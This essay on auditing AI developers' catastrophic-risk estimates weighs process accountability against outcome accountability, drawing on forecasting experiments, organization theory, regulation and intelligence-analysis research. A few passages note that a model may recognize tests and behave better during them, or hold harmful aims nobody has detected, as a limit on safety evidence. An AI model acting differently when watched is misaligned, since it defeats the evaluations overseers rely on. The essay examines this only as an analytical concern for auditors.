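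This favours process accountability in one way. More readers changed their minds, and the changes were just as good, so readers gained more from each viewing. An organization that wants its staff to learn from one another might accept slightly worse forecasts. Chang and colleagues argue that people who have to defend their thinking say things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Hybrid forecasters seem to have had most of this benefit while losing little accuracy.

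An auditor, however, reads the reasons mainly to judge the writer's own estimate. In this experiment, the group whose reasons persuaded the most readers made the least accurate forecasts, so an auditor who trusted that group for its reasons would have been misled.

Readers were impressed partly by length. They rated process and hybrid forecasters' comments as more useful than those of outcome forecasters, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of the comments and the number of guidelines used. Karvetski and colleagues later reanalysed about 58,000 of the ratings, covering 5,190 sets of reasons. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length, where 1 is a perfect match, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy.

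The same reanalysis found a correlation of only 0.07 between a rating and the accuracy of the forecast it accompanied. Chance explains some of this weakness, because an event sensibly forecast at 10% will sometimes happen. But the language model's grades of the same material correlated with accuracy at 0.23, so the raters were missing something. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over many forecasts by the same person, the correlation between ratings and accuracy rose to 0.40. Raters could therefore learn something about who was a good forecaster from enough examples, but someone auditing a developer's first risk report has only one.

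### Doubts about the experiment

Chang and colleagues had one chance to design each form of accountability, and they accept that a better process score might have changed the result. They could have told process forecasters how to improve on each guideline instead of sending only a total score and some examples of good comments. But they had three years of evidence for their guidelines, which is more than most organizations have for theirs. They also suggest that process accountability may do better where people need to coordinate, or where standard practice leads more reliably to good results.

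The researchers also acknowledge that the setting suited people who learn from results, because it offered more than 130 varied questions with clear answers, and new ones kept opening as others closed. It is unclear whether the outcome group would win with fewer opportunities to learn. The researchers think the findings apply best to moderately unpredictable events, such as those one or two years away.

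Nobody seems to have repeated the tournament experiment. Chang's doctoral dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), reports a series of studies in which accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse, although certain types helped in some contexts. This conclusion is more pessimistic than the tournament paper's, and it is a reason not to rely on the poor score of the group without accountability.

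Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined the tournament with eight other experiments. They found no overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability did better on tasks they classed as complex, and process accountability did better on simpler ones. This pattern deserves little weight as evidence against auditing complicated risk analyses, because results varied enormously between experiments, even within each class of task. The table of studies also swaps the sizes of the tournament's outcome and process groups, and lists the same numbers for an unrelated computer simulation.

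### From world events to catastrophic risk

Outcome forecasters received a new score about three times a month. A developer estimating the risk of catastrophe may never receive one, so the experiment gives no reason to think that regulators could get better estimates by holding developers accountable for outcomes. It does give some idea of what regulators lose by being unable to do so.

Auditors of catastrophic risk probably lose more from the lack of outcomes than the gap between the groups suggests, because process forecasters also saw how their questions resolved. These forecasters didn't get a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the end of the season, but someone who had given 80% to an event that never happened could see the mistake without one. The researchers also used three years of results to choose the behaviours in the process score and to check that the training worked.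 Auditors have to choose their criteria without such a record.

In other respects, a good audit could do better than the process score. An auditor can spend weeks on one analysis, question the people who wrote it, and check whether the stated probability follows from the argument. The experiment did not test this kind of accountability. It also did not show whether outcome forecasters did better because they learned from their scores or because they felt free to ignore guidelines that did not suit a question. If the freedom helped them, auditors could provide some of it by letting developers depart from the standard method when they explain why. But developers can learn from scores only if they make forecasts that can be checked against outcomes.

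*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because forecasters cannot test their calibration directly on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The review also describes an experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Only the results revealed that AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records had both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving.

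A developer's analysts could learn from such tournaments how quickly models gain dangerous abilities, and a hybrid scheme could hold them accountable for those forecasts. They would learn much less about how likely a model with those abilities is to cause a catastrophe, and auditors also have the least evidence for checking estimates of that risk.

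## When organizations judge conduct because they cannot measure results

An auditor who wants to grade a risk analysis needs to know what a good one looks like. Organization theorists and economists have studied the more general problem of how an employer can control people's work when it cannot easily tell whether the work is succeeding. One answer is to inspect how people do the work, but this helps only if the employer knows which methods succeed.

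### Two questions about measurement

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) begins with a staffing puzzle in a company's parts division. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with 22 employees, while the warehouse that stored and shipped them had about 1,400, including about 150 managers. Buyers could compare quotes from several manufacturers. Warehouse foremen had no market price for packing an order, so they watched people work and compared what they saw with written rules, which takes many managers even when everyone knows what good packing looks like.

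Managers can inspect either people's actions or the results. In Ouchi's scheme, which they should choose depends on whether they can measure the results and whether they know which actions produce them.

| | Managers know which actions work | Managers do not know which actions work |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure results** | Inspect conduct or results (Apollo moon programme) | Inspect results (fashion boutique) |
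| **They cannot measure results** | Inspect conduct (tin-can factory) | Rely on shared values and ritual (research laboratory) |

In a tin-can factory, the cans will be good if the workers and machines follow the right steps, so a supervisor can watch the steps without inspecting the cans. In a boutique, by contrast, nobody can write rules for choosing next season's dresses, but the owner can see how much each buyer's leftover stock had to be marked down.

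The Apollo engineers could specify every step and could also see whether the capsule came back. A bakery owner can likewise taste the bread or check that the staff follow the recipe. Ouchi thinks managers who can judge either conduct or results should use whichever method is cheaper. For Apollo, a single failure would have cost so much that inspecting conduct was cheaper, so hundreds of ground controllers followed each step.

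A company's research laboratory has neither option. Its managers cannot write rules that lead to discoveries, and it may take 50 years for anyone to appreciate what a discovery was worth. Ouchi expects the company to rely on what he calls clan control. It hires people whose long training has taught them to care about good science, and it encourages ceremonies such as conferences, journal articles, and seminars where newcomers get a hard time. These ceremonies reward attitudes that are likely to lead to success, and remind everyone of the goal even if they cannot tell whether they are achieving it. Ouchi warns that managers who insist on measuring performance where nobody can do so reliably will probably reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour.

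Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, combined this scheme with agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one person should pay another to act on his or her behalf. She calls a task programmable if the employer can specify the right actions in advance. Employers who cannot see what their staff are doing can buy the information by hiring more supervisors or demanding more reports. They can also pay for results, but this makes employees bear the risk of bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers give the simplest version of the model:

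y = a + e and w = s + by

Here y is the value of the work, a is the employee's effort and e is luck. The wage w consists of a fixed salary s and a bonus at rate b. Pure process accountability sets b at zero. The more luck affects the value of the work, the more of their bonus employees would trade for a higher fixed salary.

Eisenhardt tested her version on 54 small shops in a Californian shopping centre. Shops where selling was simple mostly paid a salary, while shops where it required a lot of service and product knowledge tended to pay commission. Her model correctly classified 83% of the shops, compared with 61% from guessing that every shop paid a salary. The 83% makes the model look more accurate than it is, because she fitted it to the same shops. Eisenhardt also left shared values out of the test because shop assistants come and go too quickly for such values to matter much, so the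 test provides no evidence about workplaces like the research laboratory.

Getting more information is only a partial solution for an auditor of risk analyses. An auditor with access to a developer's internal documents can find out what the analysts did, which is useful if the auditor already knows what they should have done.

### Where catastrophic AI risk belongs

Estimating catastrophic AI risk resembles the work of either the tin-can factory or the research laboratory, because the results are unavailable. Under the substitution claim, it is like the factory's work, and analysts who follow the right steps will produce a good estimate even though nobody can check it.

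*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives reasons to prefer the comparison with the laboratory, at least for the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Cotra describes the science of this risk as nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish results of behavioural tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved their models' behaviour or only taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra, who works at METR, considers much of the current talk of auditing premature because developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

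Some parts of a risk analysis, however, are understood well enough that an auditor can correct errors in them without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests of a safeguard and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tests are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. A developer that cites them as equally good evidence for a rate below 0.1% is mistaken, because that would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Another error is to assume wrongly that two safeguards fail independently. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions, both will miss 1% of them if their failures are independent, but as many as 10% if the same actions defeat both.

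Both calculations depend on inputs that are much harder to check. If a model can recognize tests and behave better during them, 300 successful tests may show very little about how it behaves otherwise. There is no accepted way to quantify this concern, or the chance that a model has harmful aims nobody has detected.

It seems best to place the overall estimate with the research laboratory and many of its components with the tin-can factory. The premise that experts know enough to prescribe good risk analysis is true of those components. For the rest, auditors can ask for reasons and look for contradictions, but they have no prescribed method to compare the work with. An auditor who gives one overall grade may give too much weight to the arithmetic because it is easier to mark.

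Ouchi's alternative, shared values (or "clan control"), is not easy to apply here. He argues that people who cannot assess each other's performance can cooperate only if their goals hardly differ. An AI company can try to hire analysts who care about safety as much as it does. But the public's interests differ somewhat from those of a company that makes money by releasing models, and the public cannot rely on the company's culture as its managers might. Ouchi also suggests that organizations in fast-growing technologies may need clan control, but elsewhere says that growth and staff turnover make it hard to achieve.

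The auditors might develop shared values instead. Hospitals depend on doctors and nurses trained in integrity as well as technical skill, and auditors of AI risk could eventually become a similar profession. Cotra's proposal also resembles a laboratory, since scientists would publish their evidence and criticize each other's. Ouchi classes seminars and journals as ceremonies, but people at seminars do sometimes find mistakes.

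### When an expert is watched

Evaluators who know how skilled experts tend to behave can still make advice worse by looking for that behaviour. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows how this can happen when an expert wants to appear competent. Its abstract numerical example can be told as a story about a fund manager.

Each year, a manager puts clients' money into one of two investments, A or B. Exactly one will do well, and each is equally likely to. Half of all managers are skilled. A skilled manager's hunch is always right when A will do well, but no better than a coin toss when B will. An unskilled manager's hunch is always a coin toss. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the managers themselves, and each manager cares only about how likely investors think he or she is to be skilled.

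A manager who follows the hunch is right three-quarters of the time when A does well and half the time when B does. Overall, the fund does well five-eighths of the time, so investors want managers to follow their hunches.

Suppose investors see only whether the fund did well. Success raises the probability that the manager is skilled from 1/2 to 3/5, and failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for failure, an apparent error that does not affect the argument.) Managers who want to look skilled therefore want the fund to do well, so they follow their hunches.

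Now suppose that investors also see which investment the manager chose. If they expect managers to follow their hunches, they will judge the probability of skill as follows:

| Manager's choice | If A does well | If B does well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing B when A does well ruins a manager's reputation, because a skilled manager would always have chosen A. Choosing A never looks worse than choosing B and sometimes looks better.

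If a manager has a hunch for B, B will do well with probability 2/3. But the manager can expect investors to put the probability of skill at 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9 after choosing A, and at 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 after choosing B. The manager therefore chooses A, which is probably the wrong investment. Investors will come to expect this, and Prat shows that no equilibrium remains in which the manager's choice reflects the hunch. The fund then does well only half the time, and investors learn nothing about who is skilled.

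This argument for secrecy holds only if one choice is a much stronger sign of skill than the other. If skilled managers also had the right hunch at least three-quarters of the time when B was going to do well, they would follow their hunches even with investors watching, and investors would learn more by seeing the choices. Evidence from real funds is thin. Prat cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though pension investors discuss strategy with their managers and mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. The two kinds of fund also differ in many other ways.

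Prat also considers decisions whose consequences people may never learn, and finds that the temptation to conform is stronger. In the example, investors who saw the manager's choice but never the return would put the probability that the manager is skilled at 3/5 after A and 1/3 after B, so managers would have no reason to choose B. Someone who estimates catastrophic risk is in much the same position. If colleagues think that only naive people give high estimates, an analyst with private grounds for a high estimate has a reason to lower it. Where frightening scenarios impress people, analysts have a reason to raise low estimates. The experiments in which people shifted their opinions towards a known audience's views showed a simpler form of the same behaviour.

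An audit can reduce this problem because the auditor reads the reasons as well as the estimate. An analyst with good documentation can defend an unpopular estimate, while Prat's manager cannot show investors a hunch.

But analysts also know things they cannot document. In *The wrong kind of information*, Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2023) model someone deciding whether to start a risky project, using some information that a court could later check and some that it could not. If the project fails, the court may punish a person who seems to have acted recklessly. Well-meaning people then neglect the information that the court cannot check, even when it is sound. Making this uncheckable information more precise always helps, but making the checkable information more precise can lead to worse decisions overall, because people become more afraid to go against it.

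The parallel with an audit is imperfect, because the court acts only after a failure. Still, an engineer who has worked with a model for a long time may suspect that it behaves well only because it recognizes the tests. If the official test results are good and the auditor credits only documented evidence, the engineer may leave the suspicion out of the report.

Observing outcomes can also be harmful when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden (2012) show in *Costly transparency*. Experts who expect people to learn the outcome may give the answer most likely to prove right, even if a small chance of disaster ought to decide the matter. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, that answer is "it will not happen". Experts can avoid this problem by giving a probability instead of a yes or no and having it graded with a proper scoring rule, but only where the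 outcome eventually becomes known.

### Regulations that require a plan

Governments have already had to regulate many risks whose results are hard to observe. They can tell firms which equipment to use, or set limits on results such as emissions. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe another option, requiring each firm to analyse its own hazards and write a plan to control them. They recommend this approach when firms differ too much for one set of detailed rules to suit them all, and when regulators struggle to measure the results they care about.

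Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, a meat or poultry processor has to examine each stage of production for hazards and identify the points where it can control them. It must also set a limit for each point, decide how often to check it, and plan what to do if something exceeds the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, and can also take their own samples. The processor does not need advance approval for its plan, but it violates the rules if the plan falls short of the requirements or if the processor ships contaminated food.

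American regulators took a similar approach to chemical accidents after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Since 1992, firms that handle large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals have had to work out what could go wrong at each site and set up procedures to prevent it.

AI developers seem to meet both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions. Their models and safeguards differ, and regulators cannot observe how close a company has come to a catastrophe. The approach also leaves the regulator less work, because the firm's own engineers, who know the product best, do the analysis. But someone still has to tell a serious plan from a weak one, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that it is often unclear what good management means.

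The best evidence that such rules work comes from pollution regulation. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants after 14 US states adopted planning requirements for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Plants subject to the requirements cut their toxic releases by more pounds than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, even though the rules required them only to plan and did not tell them how much to cut.

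However, a plant can find out whether its plan is working by measuring the chemicals it releases, and a meat processor can test for bacteria. A developer that plans against catastrophe has no comparable measurement, so Bennear's result may not apply to such developers. Other evidence was also limited at the time. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, refer to relatively few empirical studies and note that hardly anyone had tried to combine their results.

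### Procedures kept for show

Organizations sometimes keep a procedure long after anyone believes it improves the work. Meyer and Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organization needs support from outsiders, who expect it to have certain departments, plans and evaluations. It can adopt these to satisfy outsiders while the daily work carries on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and take one another's competence on trust.

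Ouchi cites Meyer and Rowan but views ritual more favorably, because he thinks ceremonies can strengthen the values that lead to good work. A safety review, for example, might remind engineers to take risk seriously, or it might produce a document for outsiders without affecting how the engineers work.

Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) applies a similar argument to auditing, which had spread in Britain from company accounts to universities and hospitals. Auditors often cannot judge the work directly, so they examine the organization's own system for controlling it. These systems leave records, and organizations learn to produce the ones auditors want. People then take comfort from an audit that may have revealed little about the quality of the work. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise confirm from the minutes that a committee reviewed the risk analysis, but never assess whether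 the analysis was sound.

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is the best-known example of a safety procedure that failed in this way. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared this documented argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. A few years later, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, a sort of danger that work on the safety case should have identified.

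Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, did not check the work properly before supporting its sign-off.

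Engineers knew that fuel should not come near a hot duct, and an attentive reviewer could have noticed the problem, so this failure was not due to a lack of knowledge. Even where experts know how to analyse a risk, requiring an analysis does not ensure that anyone thinks hard about it. The 30 years of flying also gave people false confidence, as a few years without a catastrophe could do at an AI company.

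Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written in-house by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming the aircraft was safe.

### The dispute over intelligence analysts

Despite these failures, written standards still protect honest people from bad luck and preserve lessons. An engineer who joins a chemical firm today can follow procedures that regulators developed because of Bhopal, even if they have never lived through a similar accident.

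American intelligence agencies have had to weigh these advantages against the risk that procedures become empty ritual. Critics demanded more accountability after the agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The standards that followed in 2007 mostly concerned process, and Tetlock and Mellers give the arguments for and against this emphasis.

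Supporters of process accountability say that punishing analysts for unlucky forecasts encourages them to agree with one another, in the belief that nobody can fire them all. They also doubt that anyone can score forecasts fairly, partly because time limits can be arbitrary. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the date but much closer to the truth than most colleagues. Some analysts may also overstate a threat on purpose because they think underestimating an enemy is the worse mistake.

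Supporters of outcome accountability reply that a rough measure of accuracy is better than none. They worry that analysts judged only on process will focus on convincing superiors that they are rigorous, while reviewers who share the same outlook, or fear the same boss, let errors through. Outcome accountability also gives dissenters some protection, because an analyst whose colleagues dismiss an unpopular forecast as poor work can point to the result if the forecast proves correct.

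Tetlock and Mellers observe that the kind of accountability people prefer tends to depend on whom they distrust. Critics of big companies want statistics on how they treat minority employees, and critics of public schools want test scores, because each group suspects that the institution's procedures are for show. Likewise, an audit of AI developers' methods probably won't reassure people who distrust the developers, and nobody can offer those people results instead. Dissenters inside an AI company are also at a disadvantage, because no result will arrive in time to prove an unpopular warning right. An auditor could partly make up for this by asking to see the staff's individual estimates before managers settle on one.

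A new accountability system can also change which mistakes analysts make without making them better at their work. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at recognizing countries with secret nuclear weapons programmes but need different amounts of evidence before they raise the alarm. If their superiors start to punish missed threats, all three will probably raise it sooner. They will catch more real programmes but also accuse more innocent countries, without getting better at telling which countries have programmes.

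The agencies can eventually check for this by comparing warnings with what the countries were actually doing, but auditors of catastrophic AI risk have no such check. If developers' estimates rise after audits begin, it might be because their analysts have found dangers they used to miss, or because a higher number has become safer to defend.

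## Whether better analysis produces more accurate estimates

A process score can substitute for a measure of accuracy only if better analysis produces more accurate estimates. Researchers can test whether it does in fields where outcomes become known.

### What makes a stand-in valid

Inferring an estimate's accuracy from its process score requires measuring how closely process scores and accuracy correlate in cases where both are known. The same relationship must also hold in cases where only the process score is known. Nobody can check this directly, so the inference depends on how similar the two sets of cases are.

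Suppose researchers grade many analysts' work, score their forecasts, and find a correlation of 0.3. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy that process scores account for, which is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%. If we measure both quantities in standard deviations from the average, then

expected accuracy = 0.3 × process score.

We should therefore expect an analyst whose process score is one standard deviation above average to be 0.3 standard deviations above average in accuracy. If both measures follow bell curves, this analyst has about a 62% chance of being more accurate than average. Of two analysts chosen at random, the one with the better process score will be the more accurate one about 60% of the time.

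A test this good would help an agency that hires hundreds of analysts a lot, but it would help much less in deciding whether to believe one company's estimate. However, luck affects how accurate any forecaster looks, so a measured correlation usually understates the real connection between good analysis and good judgment.

### Treating heart attacks

Hospitals record both how they treat heart attacks and how many patients die. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared these two records as ways of finding a poor hospital. They imagined two hospitals that each admit 450 heart attack patients a year, with no differences between their patients. Hospital A uses none of the four kinds of drug, such as aspirin, that trials had shown to save lives, and 30% of its patients die. Mant and Hicks estimated that full use of the drugs would cut this to 14%.

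Hospital B uses the drugs 31% as much as it should, and 25% of its patients die. An inspector who compared only deaths would need 1,350 patients from each hospital to detect the difference reliably, while one who compared treatment would need 27. The hospitals differ by 31 percentage points in treatment but by only five in deaths, because most patients would survive without the drugs and some die despite them.

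| Deaths at hospital B (30% at hospital A) | Time needed to detect the difference from deaths | Time needed to detect it from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks |
| 25% | 3 years | About 3 weeks |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

The advantage of looking at treatment grows as the difference in deaths shrinks. This is a strong argument for process scores where bad outcomes are rare, and it seems to apply even more strongly to catastrophes.

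But the inspector can rely on treatment records only because randomized trials have shown that the drugs work. Mant and Hicks warn against using process measures without evidence of this kind. They mention that an earlier analysis had suggested intravenous magnesium might also help, but large trials did not confirm this. An inspector who added magnesium to the checklist too soon would have penalized hospitals for omitting a treatment with no proven benefit. Some of the habits that auditors now look for in a risk analysis could likewise fail to make estimates more accurate, and nobody has run trials to find out.

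Even well-founded process measures can be weak predictors of outcomes. In *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, Bradley and colleagues (2006) compared standard process measures at 962 American hospitals with deaths within 30 days, adjusted for the patients' risk. The measures included whether patients received aspirin and how quickly the hospital restored blood flow to the heart. Together they explained 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24.

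Aspirin still saves lives when nearly every hospital gives it to nearly everyone who needs it, but its use then cannot explain why some hospitals lose more patients than others. The differences may come from things that are harder to measure, such as how well staff handle complications. A regulator can therefore be right to require a practice even if it is little help in identifying the best of the hospitals that follow it. Similarly, once every AI developer documents its sources and considers alternative explanations, an auditor will not be able to use those habits to tell accurate estimates from inaccurate ones.

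Other hospital research is inconsistent. The review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* covers 36 studies, some of which used the same approach but reached opposite conclusions. For instance, Walker found lower mortality at hospitals that followed recommended care more closely, while Dubois did not.

### What forecasters' reasons reveal

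Forecasting is closer to risk analysis than medicine is, and forecasters often write down their reasons. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to look for signs of good reasoning in tournaments on world events. One sign was the use of comparison classes, which are groups of similar past events that show how often such events happen. For example, one tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's desire for attention. Another noted that the last known launch had been in 2017, which gives some idea of how often launches happen.

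The software also measured dialectical complexity, which is high when a writer takes opposing views seriously and tries to reconcile them. Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, dialectical complexity correlated with accuracy at 0.20, and the use of comparison classes at 0.18. In data from tournaments between 2010 and 2015, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.32. The best of these signs therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, even though the researchers had averaged dozens of forecasts per person.

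Giving many reasons for a single conclusion was a weaker sign of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.11 in the 2019 tournament. The length of the reasons had a similar correlation, 0.12. This suggests that auditors should give a risk report more credit for dealing with serious objections than for the number of arguments supporting its conclusion.

Software analysis of forecasters' written reasons also predicted accuracy better than the forecasters' own reports of what they had done. In one year of the earlier tournaments, forecasters could tick a box to report that they had used a comparison class. These reports had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis. An auditor should be similarly wary of a checklist that a developer has filled in about its own work.

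Some signs of accuracy did not carry over from one tournament to another. The use of tentative words such as "perhaps" had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy in 2019 but only 0.03 in the earlier data.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues also tested whether a statistical model could distinguish the reasons given by elite forecasting teams from those given by ordinary trained teams. Given one example from each, it would pick the elite team's about 64% of the time. Even that figure is probably too high, because the researchers tested the model on the same data they had used to build it.

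Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, trained software to recognize good forecasters on a public website from their writing alone. Their best model distinguished the top 200 forecasters from the bottom 200 with 77% accuracy. With 1,000 in each group, which included most of the middle-ranked forecasters, the best model's accuracy fell to 65%.

Zong and colleagues also ranked people by the reasons they had written for their first forecast. Depending on the model, 64 to 67 of the 100 highest-ranked people were in the better half of forecasters, compared with 62 when people were ranked by the accuracy of that forecast. Someone with only one forecast to go on could therefore learn as much from the reasons as from the result, without waiting for the result. This is probably the most encouraging finding for auditors in this literature. But the models had to be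 trained on the results of many other forecasts, and nobody has a comparable set of results for catastrophe estimates.

A sign of good reasoning in one setting may be misleading in another. On the forecasting website, the better forecasters made more uncertain statements. But when Zong and colleagues compared financial analysts' more accurate earnings forecasts with their less accurate ones, the accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. Perhaps good forecasters are more cautious in general, but any given forecaster is more likely to be right when they feel sure. If so, an auditor who rewarded cautious language might favor the better analysts but also favor their less accurate estimates.

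### Probabilities that fit together

Auditors can also check whether a developer's probabilities are consistent with one another. For example, the chance of a catastrophe from either cyberattacks or biological weapons cannot be lower than the chance of one from cyberattacks alone. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) calls this consistency "coherence". It cites recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and introduces a questionnaire to measure how well people understand and apply the rules of probability.

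Incoherent probabilities always get a higher, and therefore worse, Brier score than some coherent set would, whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. Exactly one of the two must be true, so the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If the forecaster changes both probabilities to 50%, the squared errors add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way.

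Work on AI forecasters found a much stronger relationship than the studies of written reasons did. In 2026 FutureSearch measured how far the probabilities from nine AI agents had to move to become consistent. The most consistent agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of adjustment per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

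With only nine agents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to well over 0.9. The agents also used different models, and a more capable model may be better at both consistency and forecasting. The result therefore does not show that making an agent more consistent would make it much more accurate. FutureSearch's explanation is that once the individual forecasts are reasonable, coherence is most of what remains to get right, but for catastrophic risk the main dispute is whether the individual forecasts are reasonable.

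A coherence check cannot settle that dispute. A developer that gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 99% chance of no catastrophe is coherent, and so is one that gives 0.1% and 99.9%. The check takes little effort and catches real mistakes, but it cannot show which developer's estimate is more accurate.

A proxy for accuracy can be much better than any of these signs if it measures the forecaster instead of the forecast. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy across a wide variety of events. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) notes that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer's analysts to take such a test. This would not audit their analysis, however, and good forecasters can still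 write a bad risk report, particularly if their managers want a low estimate.

### Grading intelligence reports

The American intelligence standards of 2007 come closer to what an auditor of AI risk would use, because they are general rules for reports on subjects where the truth is hard to determine. Researchers have to know whether graders can agree on which reports meet the standards before asking whether those reports are more accurate.

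Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, gave 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems to 15 people who had marked university essays. The graders practised with the official scoring guide for two hours and appeared to reach a shared understanding of it. They then graded every report separately.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that graders always give a report the same score. Agreement was 0.37 for a single grader, which is poor by the usual conventions. It was 0.61 for the average of three graders and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Dropping the standard on visual information, which graders applied very inconsistently, raised the figure for three graders to 0.76.

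Disagreement among graders also limits how well their scores can predict accuracy. Suppose the true quality of a report's reasoning correlates at 0.5 with its accuracy. If one grader's score has a reliability of 0.37, it would be expected to correlate with accuracy at 0.5 × √0.37, or about 0.30. Averaging three graders would raise the correlation to about 0.40, and averaging fifteen would raise it to about 0.47. Anyone commissioning an audit could therefore get a noticeably better process score by paying for three independent graders instead of one.

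The graders complained that the scoring guide encouraged them to tick boxes. One felt that it rewarded writers just for adding headings and separating their information. Another found that a writer who stated a probability without explaining it could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. An AI developer graded in this way would have a reason to explain less.

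For the guide's accuracy standard, graders recorded whether a report's judgments were unclear, conditional or unconditional, and gave the most points to unconditional judgments. They did not check the report's conclusions against the facts. Scores on this standard were only weakly related to scores on the others.

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, explains that the office responsible for the standards grades a random sample of reports each year on every standard except accuracy, which is too hard to determine. In 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency said his agency's grades were steadily improving. Riehle, who once managed counterintelligence analysis at the Department of Defense, asks whether the better grades meant the reports were more successful. Marcoci and colleagues left that question to future research.

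A review of an organization's past forecasts can make it look accurate even if it failed to predict the most important events. Riehle describes how Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee commissioned a review in 1951 of 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". But the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950.

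Researchers have tested whether the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that American and British intelligence agencies recommend, improves accuracy. Analysts list the possible explanations, rate how well each piece of evidence fits each one, add up only the negative ratings, and choose the explanation with the fewest points against it. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, giving ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Explanation B has almost no evidence either way, with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method favours B, because B has one point against it and A has two.

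Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses method or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew how large each tribe was and how common various characteristics were in it, which was enough information to calculate the correct answers. The analysts who used the method were less accurate. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

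This experiment was small and used an artificial problem, and most of the analysts were new to the job. Even so, an auditor checking for the recommended method would have scored the less accurate group higher. The most helpful correction was an adjustment the researchers made to the numbers afterwards, which did not improve anyone's analysis.

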